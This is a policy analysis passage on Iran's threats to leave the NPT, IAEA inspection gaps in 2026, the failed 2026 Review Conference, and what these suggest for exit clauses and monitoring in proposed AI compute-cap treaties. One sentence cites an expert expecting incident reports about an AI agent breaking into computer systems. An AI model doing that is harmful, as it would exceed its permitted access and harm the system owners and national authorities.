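A threat that a state never carries out could still weaken the NPT. Other governments might go easy on the state for fear of driving it out, or start to treat their own membership as something to trade. Helfer would also expect members to put less effort into complying if they fear that a partner will leave. But since Iran's formal warning of 2019, Russia has seized a nuclear power plant in Ukraine, the United States and Israel have twice attacked Iran's nuclear sites, and the quarrel over disarmament has worsened. Most of the damage to the treaty therefore has more than one possible cause.

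### What inspectors could check in late 2026

By November 2026 the IAEA could inspect almost nothing in Iran. Rafael Grossi, its director general, sent member states a confidential report on 13 November, which several news agencies saw. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September and had no access to any other facility, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026). Before the attacks of June 2025, inspectors had worked in Iran almost every day.

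| What the IAEA wants to check | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Bushehr power plant | Visited in September |
| Sites bombed in June 2025, including Natanz and Fordow | No access since the attacks |
| 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent | Location and condition unknown |
| 8,599.6 kilograms of less enriched uranium | Whereabouts unknown |
| New enrichment plant at Isfahan | Never inspected; exact location unknown |

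The uranium figures come from The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). They add up to less than the 9,874.9 kilograms the IAEA gave as the total in 2025, probably because they cover only uranium in the gas form that centrifuges use. They describe the stock on 13 June 2025, so they are not a current inventory.

Iran declared the Isfahan plant the day before Israel attacked. The IAEA is "increasingly concerned" about the plant (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026) and does not know whether it holds nuclear material (The National, *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant*, 2026). The June 2025 attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. If Iran wanted to enrich its 60 percent uranium further, a plant that inspectors have never seen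 would be an obvious place to do it.

Grossi wrote that the agency "is not able to conclude" that Iran has diverted no nuclear material from peaceful use. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) rightly notes that a failure to verify is not evidence of diversion. The uranium may still be in the tunnels where analysts think Iran put it.

Iran and the Western governments disagree about who ended the inspections. *Key Arguments and Counterarguments Concerning the U.S.-E3 Proposed Draft Resolution* (2026), an unofficial paper that Iran circulated in June 2026 to oppose the resolution, quotes Grossi's statement that the agency stopped verification when the attacks began and then withdrew its inspectors for their safety. That is accurate for June 2025, but Iran's suspension law then turned the interruption into a policy.

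The heaviest fighting of the second war ended in April. Grossi says the agency is "fully prepared" to resume work at short notice, but Iran has ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances". In early November Iran argued that it has no legal duty to accept full monitoring while the United States threatens to attack it. Although inspections stopped because of the attacks, Iran's decisions have caused most of the delay since.

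Iran's fear of inspectors has some basis. Israel attacked Iran the day after the IAEA's Board found it in noncompliance in June 2025, and the war of 2026 began a day after Grossi issued another critical report. The US State Department has since offered $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear work, and Iran said the reward could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi wrote to Tehran on 12 November that his staff would protect confidential information.

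Iran could shut out the inspectors without threatening to leave the treaty, and the threat does not seem to have made other governments more lenient. In September 2026 the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in twenty years, despite Rouhani's 2019 warning. At the Board's November meeting, the United States and the E3 accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, Reuters).

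Iran may be doing the treaty more harm by staying on its own terms than it would by leaving. In a September 2025 RUSI commentary, Darya Dolzikova argued that it was unclear which would damage the treaty more. She wrote that if Iran could negotiate which inspections to accept, other members might ask for the same treatment. She also noted that India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT, have agreements that let the IAEA inspect particular items. Iran could presumably get a similar agreement if it left, though it would risk isolation or another attack. In late 2026, the IAEA may well have more access to India's civilian nuclear industry than to Iran's.

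### The Review Conference of April and May 2026

The NPT's members meet about every five years to review the treaty and try to adopt a final document by consensus. The eleventh conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, a month after Malek Shariati announced his withdrawal bill. In the briefing paper *War in the Middle East*, Mukhatzhanova (2026) had predicted that debates about the war would deepen the members' divisions.

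The United States and Iran clashed on the first day of the 2026 review conference. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, had nominated Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice presidents. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States led a long objection to the nomination and said its priority was that Iran "can never be allowed to have a nuclear weapon".

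Iran used the conference to press its complaints as a member. Flatoff reported that it had submitted five working papers after the war began. According to a summary in Iran Daily, Iran invoked the right to peaceful nuclear technology in these papers, argued that attacks on inspected sites violate the logic of the treaty, and raised Israel's position outside it. In Hirschman's terms, Iran was using voice while members of its parliament called for exit from the treaty.

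On 29 April, Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, blamed Western states for most of the treaty's problems, according to *Iran General Statement at the NPT Review Conference* (2026), from Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna. He cited 55 years without the disarmament they had promised, the stationing of American nuclear weapons in allied countries, and AUKUS, the agreement under which Britain and the United States are to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines.

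The conference's president, Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, circulated an early thirteen-page draft that dealt at length with Iran's noncompliance and the attacks on its facilities. Over four weeks he cut the text to eight pages and reduced both subjects to a single paragraph in brackets, which usually mark disagreement.

*The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (Elbahtimy, 2026) reproduces that paragraph, which expressed "serious concern" about unresolved safeguards cases without naming a country and called for a return to compliance. It named Iran only at the end, with the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons."

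Diplomats told Flatoff and Kimball that the United States insisted on keeping language that faulted Iran. Iran rejected it and objected that Viet had removed an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its sites.

The word "never" matters more for a state that talks about leaving the NPT, because the treaty's own ban would stop applying to that state once it left. But a conference document could not have bound Iran after withdrawal either. Iran publicly complained about being singled out, so it is unclear whether what "never" would mean after withdrawal mattered to its diplomats.

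On 22 May Viet announced that there was no consensus, without putting the draft to the conference. He said afterwards that "no one blocked consensus", but he called the Iran paragraph a very important reason for the failure. Elbahtimy explains that tabling the text would have forced any government that objected to do so publicly. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the American representative still blamed Iran, saying that it had held the members "hostage" and that his delegation had been ready to accept the last draft.

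Iran was probably not the only reason the 11th NPT Review Conference failed. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes it as deadlocked over a single regional issue, like the two before it. In 2015 the United States blocked a final document over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and in 2022 Russia blocked one over its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia power plant. Three different disputes have each stopped a conference, so the underlying problem is probably older than any of them.

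According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), states did not agree on matters of substance at any of the three preparatory meetings held between 2023 and 2025. The last meeting ended on 9 May 2025, five weeks before Israel attacked Iran, and left "little room for optimism", according to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kimball, 2025). Iran had some part in the lack of agreement, since it joined Russia in 2023 in objecting to the chair's summary of the discussion.

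Disarmament was the other large dispute in New York. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft. Viet also dropped passages on North Korea, nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries, and safety at Zaporizhzhia.

Elbahtimy writes that by the last day many of the treaty's traditional supporters hardly cared whether the document passed, and that other unresolved differences could have blocked it even without the Iran paragraph. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, also object that people "quickly pinned" the failure on that one paragraph. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames both the Iran war and the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously.

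The exit threats probably contributed very little. The United States wanted Iran named because of its uranium and its refusal of inspections, and Iran wanted a condemnation of the attacks. Both governments would have taken the same positions without the threats. The disputed paragraph was about compliance and did not mention withdrawal.

Because of the failure, the members lost a provision in the draft that would have set aside time at the next conference to discuss the nuclear-weapon states' reports on what they had done. On the last day the United States proposed adopting the passages on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it, and the proposal failed. The members will not hold another review conference until 2031.

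Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed that every legal commitment in the treaty still applies. Elbahtimy thinks this should offer little comfort, because treaties depend on governments continuing to invest in them. He is probably right about the long run, but it is hard to say what the missing document has changed so far.

### Has anyone else tied membership to Iran's?

Kwong's warning of a regional chain reaction rests mainly on Saudi Arabia. Its crown prince, Mohammed bin Salman, told CBS in March 2018 that if Iran developed a nuclear bomb, his country would "follow suit as soon as possible". In September 2023 he told Fox News that if Iran got one, "we have to get one".

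Both statements make an Iranian bomb the trigger. He did not say that Saudi Arabia would leave the NPT if Iran left, or that it would stay if Iran stayed. Iran could leave without building a weapon, and Saudi Arabia has made no public commitment to act in that case. A Saudi exit could still follow an Iranian one indirectly, because if Iran then built a bomb, Saudi Arabia would have to leave the treaty or break it to build its own.

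Turkey is the other country people often mention. In September 2019 President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan said he did not accept that other states had nuclear missiles while he was told he could not have them. He was objecting to the treaty's inequality and did not tie Turkey's membership to Iran's.

On 25 March 2026, less than four weeks into the war, however, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates joined ten other states in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), which calls the NPT the cornerstone of the non-proliferation system. This is weak evidence of how they would react to an Iranian exit, because Shariati announced his bill three days later and diplomats usually prepare such papers months ahead.

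The Gulf states quarrelled openly with Iran at the Review Conference, but as fellow members demanding that it comply. The treaty still has 191 parties on paper, including North Korea. No government appears to have copied Iran's threats in the seven years since Rouhani's letter.

A state can also hedge against the treaty's failure without mentioning the treaty. In September 2025, Saudi Arabia signed a mutual defence pact with Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons. It is unclear whether the pact includes nuclear protection, and Saudi Arabia had several reasons to want it, including Israel's strike on Qatar eight days earlier. If Iran's neighbours lose confidence in the NPT, they may first show it by signing agreements like this one or by insisting on their own right to enrich uranium.

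### Proposals to make leaving costlier

After North Korea left in 2003, some lawyers and governments tried to make the exit clause harder to abuse. Amending the treaty was impractical because a majority of the parties would have to ratify the change, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member of the IAEA's Board. An amendment also binds only the states that ratify it, so Iran could have avoided it by not ratifying. The proposals therefore relied on the Security Council or on the terms of nuclear exports.

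George Bunn, who helped negotiate the treaty for the United States, and the lawyer John Rhinelander argued in 2005 that the right to withdraw was not unconditional. In their view, the drafters required a state to give the Security Council three months' notice, with reasons, so that the Council would have time to act. If the Council decided that the withdrawal threatened international peace, it could use its existing powers under the UN Charter to order the state to accept continued inspections.

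Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, proposed that the Security Council adopt a binding resolution in advance, covering any state that withdrew after the IAEA had found it in noncompliance. The withdrawal would automatically count as a threat to peace, and the state would have to keep its nuclear material and equipment under safeguards or give up what it had obtained as a member. He wanted a general rule because he thought the Council's permanent members would agree more easily before a case involved one of their friends.

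In September 2009 the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887, which contained weaker versions of these ideas. The Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay" and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It also encouraged suppliers to export only on condition that they could demand their goods back and that the goods would stay under safeguards. It did not declare in advance that any withdrawal would be a threat to peace.

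| Proposal | What happened to it | What it would change for Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic Council meeting | A political promise in Resolution 1887 | Little, since an Iranian notice would bring a meeting anyway and Russia or China could veto new measures |
| Inspections that continue after exit | Left to export contracts | One benefit of leaving would disappear, on paper |
| Return of supplied equipment | Left to export contracts | Mostly the Russian-supplied plant at Bushehr, since Iran built its own centrifuges |

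France, Germany and later the European Union brought similar ideas to the NPT's own meetings from 2004. Opposition came mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, including Iran and Egypt. Its members argued that withdrawal was a sovereign right and that adding conditions would rewrite the treaty without an amendment. They also resented being asked for new commitments while the nuclear-weapon states had not disarmed.

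The Review Conference's 2010 action plan included nothing on withdrawal, but the subject still comes up. In *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), the eleven states that call themselves the Vienna Group of Ten listed "discouraging withdrawal" among their concerns.

Making exit less attractive could weaken a threat to leave. In the earlier example, the state would gain 12 by leaving, because being outside the treaty was worth 20 and giving notice added 8 to the damage it expected from an attack. If continued inspections cut the value of being outside to 5, the state would lose 3 by leaving, and its threat would no longer be believable.

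But all these proposals apply only to a state that leaves the treaty, and Iran is refusing inspections that already bind it as a member. A rule that kept those inspections in force after exit would give the IAEA another right that Iran could ignore. Harsher penalties for leaving, without harsher penalties for breach, might even encourage states to stay in the treaty while violating it, as Iran is doing now.

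### Who or what did the damage?

One view is that Iran has turned membership into a bargaining chip. If a government can get sanctions relief by promising to stay, it can repeatedly trade on its pledge not to build weapons, and other members may learn to do the same. The E3 moved some way towards this view in August 2025, when they cited the threats as a reason to doubt that Iran's programme was peaceful.

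Iran replies that the attacks did the damage. Its mission to the UN in Vienna says in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (2)* (2026) that bombing inspected sites eroded trust in the NPT and "irreparably damaged" the IAEA's standing. Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026) likewise attributes the calls to leave to lost confidence in safeguards. In November Najafi extended the complaint to the body preparing the nuclear test-ban treaty, saying its silence about the attacks showed its "growing irrelevance", Mehr News Agency reported.

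Iran has an obvious interest in this argument, but others share the concern. Mukhatzhanova (2026), in *Attacks on Nuclear Facilities*, points out that two nuclear-weapon states have attacked safeguarded facilities in two non-nuclear states, counting Russia's attacks in Ukraine. Both attackers are depositaries of the treaty. Experts cited in L'Orient Today's *Failure of UN talks on nuclear nonproliferation* fear that some non-nuclear states may question whether non-proliferation is still the best guarantee of their security.

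The dates help separate these two accounts. From May 2019 to June 2025, Iran threatened to leave several times. Saboteurs damaged some of its nuclear sites, but no state openly bombed them. No other member made a similar threat in those years, and inspectors kept working. If threats alone did serious harm to the treaty, some of that harm should have appeared then.

But the same period also counts against Iran's version, because the IAEA had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production years before Israel attacked. Iran had cut back monitoring to pressure other governments over sanctions. It was using inspections, rather than its membership, as leverage, and this harmed the treaty.

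According to Flatoff, the Iranian lawmaker Fada Hossein Maleki said in March 2026 that the strikes offered an "opportune moment" to reconsider Iran's international commitments. Hardliners such as Zolnour had already wanted to suspend the treaty in 2019.

A third view is that the exit clause, and even the threats to use it, keep reluctant states in the treaty. In the 1960s, Italy and West Germany objected to a treaty of unlimited duration, and the clause made it easier for hesitant governments to sign. In Iran, a government can tell its critics that leaving remains an option, and a Majlis committee can receive a withdrawal bill that never comes to a vote. On this view, the threats relieved pressure that might otherwise have forced Iran to leave.

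Iran's record fits this fairly well, because it has stayed in the treaty through sanctions and two wars. But Iran also had good reasons to stay that were unrelated to the withdrawal clause, above all the risk of another attack during the notice period. Calls to leave have also spread since 2019, from a handful of lawmakers to the Assembly of Experts, which would be surprising if the threats were relieving the pressure to leave.

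Removing the right to leave the treaty would not necessarily keep a determined state in it. The UN Charter has no exit clause, but Indonesia withdrew from the United Nations in 1965 and returned the following year.

Better evidence could come from several places:

- **Another member sets a condition for staying in the NPT.** If it asks for relief or aid and cites what Iran obtained, it has learned to bargain with its membership. If it asks for protection from attack and cites Natanz or Zaporizhzhia, Iran's account gains support.
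- **Iran receives a credible promise that nobody will attack its nuclear sites.** If inspectors then return to Isfahan while the sanctions are still in place, fear of attack was the main obstacle. If Iran demands sanctions relief for the same access, it was also using the inspections to bargain.
- **The Security Council adopts a binding rule that makes leaving costlier.** If reluctant members rush to leave before it takes effect, an easy exit was keeping them in.

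The second test is the most likely to happen, because Iran has already said it will cooperate more only if the threats against it end. Grossi's "gradual measures" could start it on a small scale. If Iran let inspectors into one bombed site in return for a pause in American threats, and then into a second on the same terms, outsiders would learn more about its motives than they have from seven years of speeches about withdrawal.

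## Exit rights and exit threats in agreements on artificial intelligence

Governments have signed very few international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), and none of the public ones limits how capable an AI system may become. Researchers have drafted treaties that would, and at least one of them took its exit clause almost word for word from the NPT. Iran's record should interest these drafters because Iran spent years bargaining with threats to use such a clause but never used it. The comparison rests on one case that has not ended, and AI differs from uranium in ways that sometimes reverse the lesson.

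### The agreements that exist

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in Vilnius in September 2024. The treaty requires its parties to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence or limit how capable AI systems can be.

Article 35 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence lets a party leave, or "denounce", the convention at any time by notifying the Council's Secretary General, without giving a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after three months have passed, so a state whose letter arrived on 10 January would be out on 1 May. The convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council members, to enter into force, and a March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's *Framework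 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still described that as a future event. A threat to leave would have little force, since the convention mostly governs how a state treats people at home and an exit would do other governments little harm.

President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, it is one page long and has no legal force. The companies promise internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the process. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The long passages quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) contain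 no penalty and no procedure for leaving. A company could simply stop complying. Apart from protecting its reputation, its main reason to continue may be that a public walkout would make governments more likely to turn these steps into law, a possibility the accord mentions.

The United States and China have agreed only to talk, in an agreement that CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported after the two presidents met in September. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the two governments to notify each other of dangerous incidents rather than comprehensive rules. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger for a notification would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents.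 Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

The relationship has been strained since. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Three days later Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reported that the disputes over chips and export controls remained open. Either side can end the dialogue by not attending, but a threat to do so would put at risk a channel the other side has barely used.

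### Exit clauses in three proposals

The proposed treaties are more ambitious. They mostly limit the computation a developer may use to train an AI system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Drafters choose this measure because inspectors can check it, though it is only a rough guide to what the finished system can do.

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on systems above 10^24 FLOP. Its withdrawal clause copies Article X's test, including the statement of reasons, but lengthens the notice period to six months. It also drops a safeguard by requiring notice only to the UN Secretary-General, not to the other parties or the Security Council. The draft places no duties on a withdrawing state after the six months end.

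Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go much further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Their draft has the same 10^24 limit, puts nearly all large groups of AI chips under monitoring, and restricts research. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if built with present methods. They concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist.

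The MIRI draft has unlimited duration and requires twelve months' notice to withdraw. A departing state must help the treaty's technical body certify that the state will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. The state also remains subject to Article XII, which lets parties use sabotage or military force as a last resort against anyone, member or not, who is trying to build superintelligence.

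Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is the most useful of the three on exit because he compares clauses from eight earlier agreements, including the NPT, although his appendix gives the NPT's notice period as six months instead of three. He imagines a five-year cap on training signed by the NATO countries and China, during which a new organisation would work out when to relax the cap. A state could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

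| Agreement or proposal | Notice | After exit |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | Three months, with reasons | No duties under the treaty itself |
| Council of Europe convention | Three to four months, no reasons needed | No duties |
| Miotti | Six months, with reasons | No duties |
| Finke | Four months, after extraordinary events | Left open |
| Scher and colleagues | Twelve months | Leaver certified as unable to build dangerous AI, and still exposed to force |

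Finke wants the notice period to protect a member that honours the cap while a country outside the treaty catches up. He notes that the fastest build of a leading AI data centre so far took around four months, so a member that gave notice when an outsider broke ground would be free of the treaty by the time the data centre was ready. The MIRI authors instead want to protect the members who stay, by giving them a year to make sure that the leaver is harmless, or to stop it.

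Finke's reasoning may support a longer period than he recommends. The outsider would still have to train a system in its new data centre, and the members would start with more chips and better methods. He accepts that build times may shorten, and that his figure assumes members have no reliable way to detect the outsider's chips in advance.

### What Iran suggests about AI

An exit threat has more force if the state could quickly resume the forbidden work. By this measure, exits from an AI agreement would be alarming. The MIRI draft allows a group of chips equal to 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, to run without monitoring. According to the draft, these perform 15,824 trillion operations a second, so they would need about two years of continuous work to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. A state that left the treaty with 10,000 H100s could pass that limit in about 28 hours, and could train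 a system with a hundred times as much computation in roughly four months. Actual times would be longer because chips never run at full speed, but the largest data centres hold far more than 10,000 of them.

In June 2025, Iran still had to enrich its uranium further and then make a weapon from it. An AI power that had merely obeyed a cap would still have its chips, its engineers and their knowledge. Volpe's argument about nuclear latency suggests that this would also be a problem for the state threatening to leave. If it could break the cap within days, it could easily frighten other states, but they would have trouble believing that it would stay within the cap after they made a concession. Continuous monitoring of its chips would help make that promise believable, which gives a state that wants to bargain some reason to keep the inspectors in.

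Iran's suspension of inspections has a close counterpart in New START, the nuclear arms treaty between Russia and the United States. Finke describes how Russia suspended its participation while accusing Washington of noncompliance. Russia never withdrew, and the treaty has since expired. Under an AI agreement, a government could delay inspectors at a data centre, report its training runs late, or claim that a large run was for medicine. Each of these would be harder to respond to than a formal withdrawal.

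The MIRI draft offers a partial remedy by requiring written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for any training run above 10^22 FLOP. A government that shut the inspectors out could no longer lawfully do such training, whereas Iran can run the Bushehr power plant with few inspections. This would matter most to a state that still wanted to look compliant.

A state that gives notice of withdrawal risks being attacked before the notice period ends, and this risk has probably done most to keep Iran in the NPT. Other governments can use the period to negotiate, but they also know how long they have to attack. Article XII of the MIRI draft explicitly permits force on credible evidence that a state "imminently intends" to pursue superintelligence, and a withdrawal notice could easily count as part of that evidence. A state that expected this would have good reason to move its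 chips and software before giving notice, or not to give notice at all.

Scher and colleagues list the June 2025 strikes on Iran as a precedent for these "Protective Actions", along with Stuxnet, the computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges. States have used force in this way, but the aftermath of the strikes is discouraging. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still could not say where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. In AI, the most valuable thing may be a file that fits on a few disks, so an attack could destroy the data centre and leave the attackers with even less idea of what had survived.

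### Where the comparison fails

Iran is a middling power that tried to move stronger ones, whereas the states most likely to leave an AI treaty, or to gain from threatening to leave, are the ones that lead in AI. Finke assumes that American systems are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. The United States has used exit clauses before, leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 2002 and the Paris climate agreement twice.

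Other countries could not easily keep the United States or China in a treaty by bombing data centres in Texas or Inner Mongolia. In terms of the bargaining example used earlier for Iran, a strike would do the opponent so much harm that it could only wait, concede or leave too. That strengthens the position of the government threatening to leave, because its opponent lacks the option that most weakened Iran's threat.

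The institutions would also be weaker against such a state. The IAEA's Board could find Iran in noncompliance over its protests, and the E3 could bring back UN sanctions without a vote that Russia or China could veto. In the MIRI draft, the Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and can act only by consensus, so either could block a finding that it had violated the agreement or a challenge inspection of a suspicious site. The draft expects both to rely on their own intelligence services, which is realistic, but it means that each would also judge the other.

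The effect of a withdrawal also depends on the number of parties. If Iran left the NPT, about 190 states would remain bound. An AI treaty might have very few important members. Miotti's treaty needs only two ratifications to enter into force, so if no other state had joined, one departure would leave it with a single party. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the size of warships, one power's notice would terminate the treaty for everybody. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the whole treaty lapsed two years later.

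If one party's exit would destroy an AI agreement, the other side has more to lose and so more reason to concede to a threat to leave. The party that left would also lose more, because its main rival would be free of every limit. Iran's exit from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have freed any particular rival, because Israel, the one Iran fears most in its region, was never bound by the treaty. A government that believes AI is as dangerous as the agreement's drafters think should find it hard to carry out a threat to leave, and its opponent would know this. A government that joined mainly to slow its rival down would find it easier, provided it thought it could win a race.

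Software is also harder to find than uranium. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, seal it and count it again, but a trained AI system is a set of numbers that anyone with access can copy while leaving the original in place. Drafters therefore track chips, which are expensive, come from few factories and use a lot of electricity. This may work about as well as counting centrifuges for large projects, but Scher and colleagues admit that it would miss smaller ones, such as a few researchers trying a new approach on ordinary hardware.

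A treaty on AI chips could lose much of its value before anyone formally left it. After Iran removed the IAEA's monitoring equipment in 2022, the agency never recovered its count of Iran's centrifuges. Chip factories produce far more units than Iran's workshops did, so a few unmonitored months might leave a gap in the count that no later inspection could close.

Iran's economic grievances only partly fit the grounds for withdrawal in Article X. Restrictions on chip exports would fit a similar clause in an AI treaty rather well, because the treaty would count chips. China could cite rules such as those of 16 November, and the United States could cite chip smuggling. The two countries already quarrel about both, so each could readily cite "extraordinary events" as grounds for leaving.

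### How far AI moves during a notice period

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's three-month notice period for withdrawal was tolerable in 1968, when building a bomb took years, but AI may change much faster. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI systems, estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person, doubles roughly every four months.

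If that rate holds, the length grows by a factor of 2^(n/4) over a notice period of n months. The table shows the result for the periods in the drafts. It also includes a faster and a slower doubling in case the estimate is wrong.

| Doubling time | 3 months' notice | 4 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 4.0 times | 16 times |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.0 times | 2.8 times | 8.0 times |
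| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |

At the four-month doubling rate, if AI systems could do jobs that take a person two working days when the notice arrived, they could do jobs of about three and a half days after three months and sixteen days, or more than three working weeks, after a year. North Korea and the United States took sixteen months to get from the suspension of North Korea's withdrawal notice in June 1993 to the Agreed Framework. Over sixteen months, the length of job AI systems could do would grow sixteenfold, so a negotiation at that pace would end with a technology quite different from the one it began with.

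These numbers measure the length of tasks, so a system that handles tasks eight times as long is not eight times as dangerous. One extra ability, such as breaking into well-defended computers, might matter more than any increase in length. The estimate also comes from a company describing its own field, and the trend could slow or stop.

That growth rate also describes AI development without a treaty. A member that kept to a training cap until its last day would advance more slowly, although under Finke's plan better methods and data would still bring some progress. Growth at the full rate would happen mainly in countries outside the treaty and in any member that was cheating. A long notice period therefore hurts an honest member that leaves while facing a fast-moving outsider, but it helps everyone else if the departing member is the threat. Finke, who argues for four months, and MIRI, which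 argues for twelve, are each right about the situation they have in mind.

One way to reconcile them would be a notice period that is normally long but shortens if the parties jointly confirm that an outsider has passed the cap. The parties would need a way to confirm this quickly, and a member that wanted to leave early would have a strong incentive to exaggerate what it had seen.

### Which design choices survive the Iranian test

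The NPT requires inspections to continue until the day a state leaves, but North Korea refused inspectors throughout its notice period, and Iran refuses them now without having given notice. An AI treaty would do better to rely on physical arrangements that stay in place when a government changes its mind, such as keeping chips in monitored buildings. Finke mentions a stronger idea from other researchers, in which the parties hold digital keys to each other's AI hardware and could stop it by withholding them, even after a state leaves the treaty. Finke does not assume that such a system will exist, and it is hard to imagine Washington or Beijing giving the other that power.

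The threat of losing benefits would deter some states from leaving. Scher and colleagues suggest offering members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A country that rents its computing power from abroad would lose it by leaving, a much heavier loss than the NPT can impose on Iran, because Iran built its own centrifuges. The leading powers make or control what they need, so the penalty would fall mainly on the states whose exit would matter least.

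Duties that survive exit address the central problem of a state that uses its membership to prepare and then leaves. The most demanding version is MIRI's certificate, which would require a departing state to prove that it is unable to build dangerous AI. A state that can prove this has little reason to leave, unless it objects to the treaty itself. A state that wants to build dangerous AI would not give the proof, and would be better off staying in and cheating. The NPT has had the same trouble with a much weaker rule. Iran already has a duty to account for its uranium, and the IAEA has been asking for that account since June 2025.

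Taiwan is a more modest precedent for inspections without membership. It is not a party to the NPT but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the agency and the United States. The MIRI authors cite this arrangement as a model for bringing Taiwan's chip factories under their treaty. A departing state might accept something similar in return for continued trade. Because its participation would be voluntary, it could bargain over the terms, but Iran has also bargained over inspections while a member of the NPT.

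An AI agreement could require its parties to meet within two weeks of a withdrawal notice, which would take little effort and would probably help. In 1993 American and North Korean officials did not begin talks until ten days before North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT was due to take effect. The requirement should also apply when a member shuts out inspectors or stops reporting, because Iran has done both without triggering anything under the NPT itself. The drawback is that a meeting rewards the threat with attention, which was much of what North Korea gained in 1993, and some governments would send a notice for that alone.

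The most important choice in an AI treaty seems to be how to penalize members that reduce cooperation without leaving, which is also the choice that the drafters of Article X had least reason to think about. If a state would be punished for leaving but only criticized for obstruction, it will obstruct. The treaty could borrow the reversed vote from UN snapback and automatically suspend a member's chip imports after, say, thirty days without inspections, unless the other parties voted to wait.

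The record of snapback, the mechanism for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, is a reason for caution about using a similar penalty in an AI agreement. Its expiry date gave Iran a reason to try to outlast Britain, France and Germany (the E3), so an AI version should not expire. A more serious problem is that restoring the sanctions punished Iran but did little to obtain compliance, and inspectors did not return to the bombed sites. If the United States or China broke an AI treaty, the main penalty would be for the other to stop complying too, so a dispute over one building could unravel the treaty.

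Automatic exit triggers would leave less room for bargaining over withdrawal. The treaty could state in advance that its limits end if, for instance, a non-member trains a system above the cap. The main difficulty, as the Majlis bill for automatic withdrawal shows, is that somebody must decide whether the trigger has occurred. A problem Finke raises about conditions for relaxing a treaty also applies to these triggers. Companies and governments with money at stake would work to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and others would work to prevent it. A firm that wanted to end the cap could secretly help a non-member exceed it. A trigger that forced a meeting, or raised the cap by a fixed amount, would be safer than one that ended the treaty.

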